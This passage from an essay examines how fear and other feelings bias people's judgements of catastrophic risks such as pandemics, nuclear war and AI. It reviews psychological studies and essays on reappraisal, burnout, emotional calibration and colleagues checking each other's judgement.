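One objection is that the planner's feelings will influence her estimates. Vividly imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely, and she will be imagining only one of her three risks. Suppose that after a year of picturing crowded wards, she raises her estimate of the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 3% to 6%, which is now above her estimate for AI. If she can't name any new evidence to justify the increase, she should return to 3%.

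Her ranking could also shift without any change in the probabilities. If her attention is limited, she will read more about pandemics than about AI and learn of more ways to prevent them. Pandemics may then look easier to prevent only because she knows more about them. Going back to her written estimates won't correct this, because her knowledge has changed. Before ranking the risks again, she could spend equal time reading about ways to reduce each one, and ask someone who has taken AI to heart what she has missed.

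Even if she avoided all feeling, recent disasters and easily imagined victims would still bias her ranking. She also can't realistically feel every risk equally, because AI is much harder to picture than a hospital ward. If she chooses a feeling deliberately, she at least knows which way it is likely to bias her.

The objection is more serious when a person refuses to learn about a risk as well as to feel anything about it. A risk that someone can't bear to read about will either drop out of their ranking or stay at their first estimate. Hutchinson could take account of s-risks by asking a trusted colleague for a probability and a short list of useful actions, without the scenarios. She would be relying on the colleague's judgement, but that is better than treating the risk as zero.

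How much a biased ranking matters depends on a person's job. If the planner overrates pandemics, her hospital ends up somewhat better prepared for one than it needed to be. A foundation officer who divides $100 million among nuclear, pandemic and AI projects could misdirect much of it by making the same mistake. Barnard said feeling the risk from AI had made him worse at comparing problems, which is most of what such an officer does. The officer therefore has a stronger reason than the planner to keep some emotional distance from all three risks, or at least to share the decision with colleagues who feel strongly about different ones.

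## Staying engaged without losing judgement

A hospital planner who cares deeply about pandemics still has to write a sensible outbreak plan, even when the news has frightened her. Psychologists have studied several ways to limit a feeling's effect on a decision without getting rid of the feeling.

### Naming the source of a feeling

One way to stay engaged without losing judgement is to ask where a feeling came from. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports an experiment in which researchers telephoned 84 people in good or bad weather and asked how satisfied they were with life. People gave lower ratings in bad weather, apparently because they took their gloom as information about their lives. The effect disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. The question gave people another explanation for feeling low, so they discounted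 the feeling.

In nine replications with 2,046 people in total, mood mostly had no significant effect on ratings of happiness or life satisfaction, and the effects that were significant were much smaller than in earlier research. If mood barely changes a judgement, people can't correct the judgement much by identifying what caused their mood.

A test of the naming question itself gave a more favourable result. For *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic*, O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues (2020) telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home and asked 114 of them, chosen at random, how the pandemic was making them feel. These patients then rated their satisfaction with life 1.01 points higher on a ten-point scale than the other 86 did, but they also rated their happiness at that moment 0.64 points higher. If the question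 had only helped them discount their gloom, their happiness rating should not have risen, so they may simply have liked someone taking an interest. O'Donnell and colleagues had also thought it plausible that the question would lower the ratings, so the result is not a strong test of the theory.

There is better evidence that fear tends to raise people's estimates of danger. So someone about to raise their estimate of the chance of nuclear war can reasonably ask what else has upset them that day. This helps only if the emotion comes from something unrelated to the risk. If the dread comes from a report about a lapsed arms treaty, they have to judge how much the report should change their estimate.

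### Telling feelings apart

Some people can say whether they are angry, sad or nervous, while others know only that they feel bad. *Being Emotional During Decision Making* (Seo and Barrett, 2007) studied whether this difference matters for decisions. For 20 business days, 101 members of American investment clubs checked their investments on a website, rated their feelings, and then traded 12 anonymous stocks with an imaginary $10,000. They earned between $100 and $1,000 in real money, depending on their results.

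The researchers measured how intense each investor's feelings were and how much the risk in their portfolio varied with those feelings. They also checked whether each person's ratings of "sad", "angry" and "nervous" rose and fell together. If the ratings did, the person was probably not telling these feelings apart.

| Characteristic of the investor | Correlation with investment returns |
|---|---|
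| More intense feelings | 0.23 |
| Feelings had less influence on risk-taking | 0.27 |
| Told negative feelings apart | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Told positive feelings apart | 0.04 (not significant) |

The best investors therefore tended to feel strongly without letting their feelings determine how much risk they took. But investors saw their gains and losses just before they rated their feelings, so their results may have caused these strong feelings. At least one person scored more than six standard deviations below average on resisting the influence of feelings, and a few such people could account for much of the 0.27.

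Seo and Barrett conclude that telling negative feelings apart improved returns by weakening the influence of feelings on risk-taking. Investors who told them apart were less influenced by their feelings (a correlation of 0.23), but they did not earn more overall. In a 20-day simulation with 101 investors, reported in *Affect and the Framing Effect Within Individuals Over Time* (Seo, Goldfarb and Barrett, 2010), people took more risks after losses, but did so less or not at all when they also had pleasant or unpleasant feelings. This suggests that having feelings is not always worse than having none, at least when trading stocks.

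Telling fear from anger also helps people judge catastrophic risks. The two tend to push estimates of danger in opposite directions, so a person who knows which one they feel also knows which way their estimate may be wrong.

### Changing the thought or hiding the feeling

Psychologists distinguish reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently to change the emotion it arouses, from suppression, which means hiding an emotion. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist James Gross showed 120 students a disgusting medical film. He asked some to view it with detachment, some to hide their reactions, and the rest just to watch. Those who viewed it with detachment felt less disgust than those who just watched. Those who hid their reactions felt as much disgust as those who just watched, and their bodies showed more signs of stress. In later experiments by Jane Richards and Gross,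 people who hid their feelings also remembered less of what they had seen, but people who used reappraisal did not.

Reappraisal can change choices too. In 2009, Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues asked people to think like a professional trader, treating each gamble as one of many. This made them less averse to losses and reduced their physical reaction to losing. The same approach might have helped the healthy players who stopped betting on a favourable coin toss. But nobody can treat a nuclear war as one loss among many, so reappraising that risk in the same way would be a mistake.

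Some reappraisals reduce fear by changing what a person believes about the danger. A frightened official who decides that the experts must have a nuclear crisis under control will feel better, but may have no evidence for that belief. It is safer for the official to think differently about the task, leaving the estimated risk of war unchanged and concentrating on the next job, such as checking that the emergency telephone line works.

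### How much alarm a long danger justifies

Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, advises people not to let their mood follow the state of the world. He compares mood to a meter with perhaps seven or twelve settings of grimness, which might be enough for a detective searching for one kidnapped child but can't represent the lives of billions of people. A mood that followed the world would either stay at maximum grimness or swing with distant events that have little to do with the person's day. Soares thinks people should become grim when their work is hard and needs concentration, and relax when they can, so that someone resolved to prevent a catastrophe can still enjoy a picnic.

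He offers an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the research on scope insensitivity. A person can instead write down an estimate of the danger's size.

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, argues that what people should give up in an emergency depends partly on how long it will last. Skipping sleep may help someone with a five-hour deadline, but not someone with a year of work ahead.

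Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week, burns out after 40 weeks and needs 26 weeks off, while another works 40 hours a week throughout.

| Time since they started | Hours worked by the one who burns out | Hours worked by the steady one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 weeks | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 66 weeks | 2,400 | 2,640 |

The faster pace is better only if the danger will be settled within about a year. Salamon would not be surprised if the period of highest risk from AI were a couple of years away or more than thirty years away.

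She puts more weight on whether anyone knows what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage has a good reason to take a dull job with long hours. Nobody has an equally clear plan for making AI safe, so she thinks people should keep up friendships, hobbies and broad skills that may turn out to be useful. If an emergency has woken someone up to what matters, they should seem unusually able to get interested in new things. Someone who lives on stimulants and has no time for exercise or textbooks is probably using up abilities they will need later.

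Her evidence is anecdotal. Many people told her that they had lost serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety. In a comment, she describes deciding around 2016 to put off having a child, partly because of AI. She says that after a while she fell into a kind of depression in which she found it hard to care about anything, though she can't know how she would have felt if she hadn't put it off. One reader objected that some people need the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do difficult work without breaking down.

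Spencer Greenberg, in a podcast interview with Rodriguez (2026), argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but harms their health and judgement if it continues for months. He points out that Olympic athletes rest because they want to win. The comparison supports taking time off, but is less useful for deciding how calm people should be while they work.

Greenberg recommends acceptance, meaning that people stop fighting the facts in their minds so that they can act on them. His model is a patient who is probably dying, accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. A standard exercise in therapy for anxiety is to ask whether the danger is real, but people who work on these risks have usually gone over the evidence many times, so Greenberg instead asks them to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel. Although Rodriguez had felt that strong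 fear was the correct response to the facts, she found that she would turn the dial far down, but not to zero.

Rodriguez also focuses on the futures in which her work could make a difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that it is safe anyway, and a 50% chance that its future depends on what people do. They can reasonably plan for the last case, since their work changes nothing in the others. But if asked how likely it is that nothing can help, they should still say 20%.

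### Whether calm is denial

Some people would call all this advice a way to avoid facing the risk. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes living in two worlds, one that moves at its usual pace and one in which AI will transform everything within a few years. Its writer can bear the faster world only for minutes or hours at a time, and calls life in the slower one "ultimately a form of denial".

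Fear is a poor measure of whether someone has accepted a fact. A surgeon can know that a patient may die on the table and still operate with steady hands. Calm is sometimes a form of denial, as it may be for people who avoid the test for Huntington's disease, but denial shows in what people refuse to learn and fail to do. Someone who can state the risk, reads the worst reports and changes plans when the evidence changes is not in denial, even if they are calm. Being too terrified to open those reports is closer to denial.

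### Treating a feeling as a claim

"Hangry" people are angry because they are hungry, but they usually blame someone else. NPR's *How hunger pangs make nice people hangry* (2018) describes research in which hungry people reacted much more strongly to negative images than people who had recently eaten. Elizabeth Davis, a psychologist who didn't take part in the research, told NPR that people seem less likely to become hangry if they are aware of their emotions.

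In *Generalized Hangriness*, the LessWrong writer johnswentworth (2025) extends the idea to other emotions. The essay treats a feeling as a claim about the world, which can be true or false, and which can reveal something useful even when it is false. In one example, a programmer is furious about badly documented software. The software may well be bad, but the fury comes mostly from tiredness. The essay suggests imagining the emotion as a person and asking whether their stated complaint is really what is bothering them.

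Someone who reads a report about missile tests late at night may feel sure that war is coming. They can eat, sleep and look again in the morning. If the feeling has gone and the facts are the same, it came mostly from reading late at night. If the feeling persists, they can ask what in the report supports it.

A person may also misuse this check to dismiss every unwelcome feeling. One reader of *Generalized Hangriness* advised people who tend to suppress negative emotions to notice what upsets them when they are hungry, since it probably bothers them at other times too. Another reader pointed out that pleasant feelings can also be false. Relief after an AI company publishes a reassuring safety report should get the same check as dread after an alarming one.

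### When alarm comes from somewhere else

Valentine Smith's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) applies a more radical version of this idea to AI. It suggests that some people carry distress from infancy, before they had words for it, and experience it as horror at the state of the world. When they meet others like them, they confirm each other's horror, but nobody comforts the original distress, so the warnings have to grow louder.

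Smith also argues that frightening people makes sense when a house is on fire but not when it is sinking slowly into quicksand, because the fear will exhaust them long before they get out. His evidence is personal observation. At a retreat in 2015, he was explaining how humanity was ignoring its real problems. A facilitator who hadn't followed the argument said he seemed upset and offered him a hug, and Smith burst into tears. Readers have disagreed about how far his account applies. Some recognised themselves in it, while others felt no such distress and still thought AI likely to wipe out humanity.

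He concedes that the danger may be real, that he doesn't know whether his explanation is right, and that the explanation would be hard to disprove. As a check, he proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 feels basically the same as 2025. The first commenter to reply objected that most people they knew who expected advanced AI soon considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not count much against them. The condition is also vague. For example, people may disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident has already changed the situation.

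A psychological explanation of fear doesn't show whether the thing feared is dangerous. Suppose the arguments about AI alone would lead someone to estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe, but alarm has pushed their estimate to 20%. If they discover that the alarm comes from their childhood, they should go back to 10%, not to zero. Calm has psychological explanations too, such as the wish for a tolerable view of the future, but these don't prove that the danger is real.

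Smith's explanation matters more for how much to trust other people's alarm. Salamon makes the related point, in a comment on her essay, that emergency messages spread partly because they include appeals to pass them on, so hearing one many times is weak evidence that it is true. She adds that this doesn't make any particular warning false. It is a reason to examine the argument slowly, especially when acting on the message would require sacrifices.

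### Signs of trouble

The first four signs in the table suggest that engagement is damaging a person's judgement, and the last suggests that detachment is. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and nobody appears to have tested how well any of them predicts bad decisions.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates move without new evidence | Keep a dated list of changes, with a reason for each | The person found a mistake in their earlier reasoning |
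| Constant news checking | Ask whether any of the last ten checks changed a decision | Following the news is part of their job |
| Every plan seems urgent | Ask what would be lost if each plan waited a month | They are in the middle of a real crisis |
| They can't state the other side | Explain the opposing view to someone who holds it, and ask whether it is accurate | They are new to the subject |
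| Stated beliefs never affect action | Name one thing they would do differently if the risk were ten times smaller | They can't do anything useful about it |

For people who check the news to unwind, Greenberg recommends replacing it with another restful activity that they will be glad to have done, such as a walk or a call with a friend, because more work won't meet the need for rest.

Detachment is harder to notice, because a person who reasons calmly looks sensible. A biologist might say at conferences that there is a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic, but never ask whether their own laboratory locks its freezers. Their estimate might be right, but they aren't acting on it.

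### Colleagues who check each other

Few people can be alarmed enough to notice every warning and still calm enough to judge each one, but two colleagues can divide the work. There appears to be no direct study of such pairs, but an example with invented numbers shows how they might work. An engaged colleague is alarmed by 90% of reports of real problems and 30% of harmless reports. A detached colleague is alarmed by 60% of reports of real problems and 5% of harmless ones. Between them they read 100 reports of real problems and 1,000 harmless ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

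| When the team investigates | Real problems investigated | Harmless reports investigated |
|---|---|---|
| When the engaged colleague is alarmed | 90 | 300 |
| When the detached colleague is alarmed | 60 | 50 |
| When either is alarmed | 96 | 335 |
| Only when both are alarmed | 54 | 15 |

If a report takes an hour to investigate, the team should investigate it whenever either colleague is alarmed. Requiring both to be alarmed would save a lot of time but miss 46 real problems. The team can wait to take an expensive step, such as closing a laboratory, until the investigation has convinced both colleagues.

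The benefit shrinks if the colleagues influence each other's estimates, so they should write them down separately, with reasons, before they talk. Then each can try to state the other's case well enough for the other to accept it. The engaged colleague may know of a route to disaster that the detached one has never pictured, and the detached one may notice that a frightening report rests on a single source.

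Members of a group also need a way to question each other's feelings without giving offence. *Generalized Hangriness* considers this the most valuable use of its approach. When everyone in the group accepts that feelings can mislead, one member can suggest that another's worry comes from tiredness, admit that this guess may be wrong, and propose a way to find out. The essay warns that people can misuse this to dismiss a valid complaint. A manager who tells a worried engineer to get some sleep should therefore look at the engineer's evidence the next day, and let the engineer ask what the manager's calm is based on.
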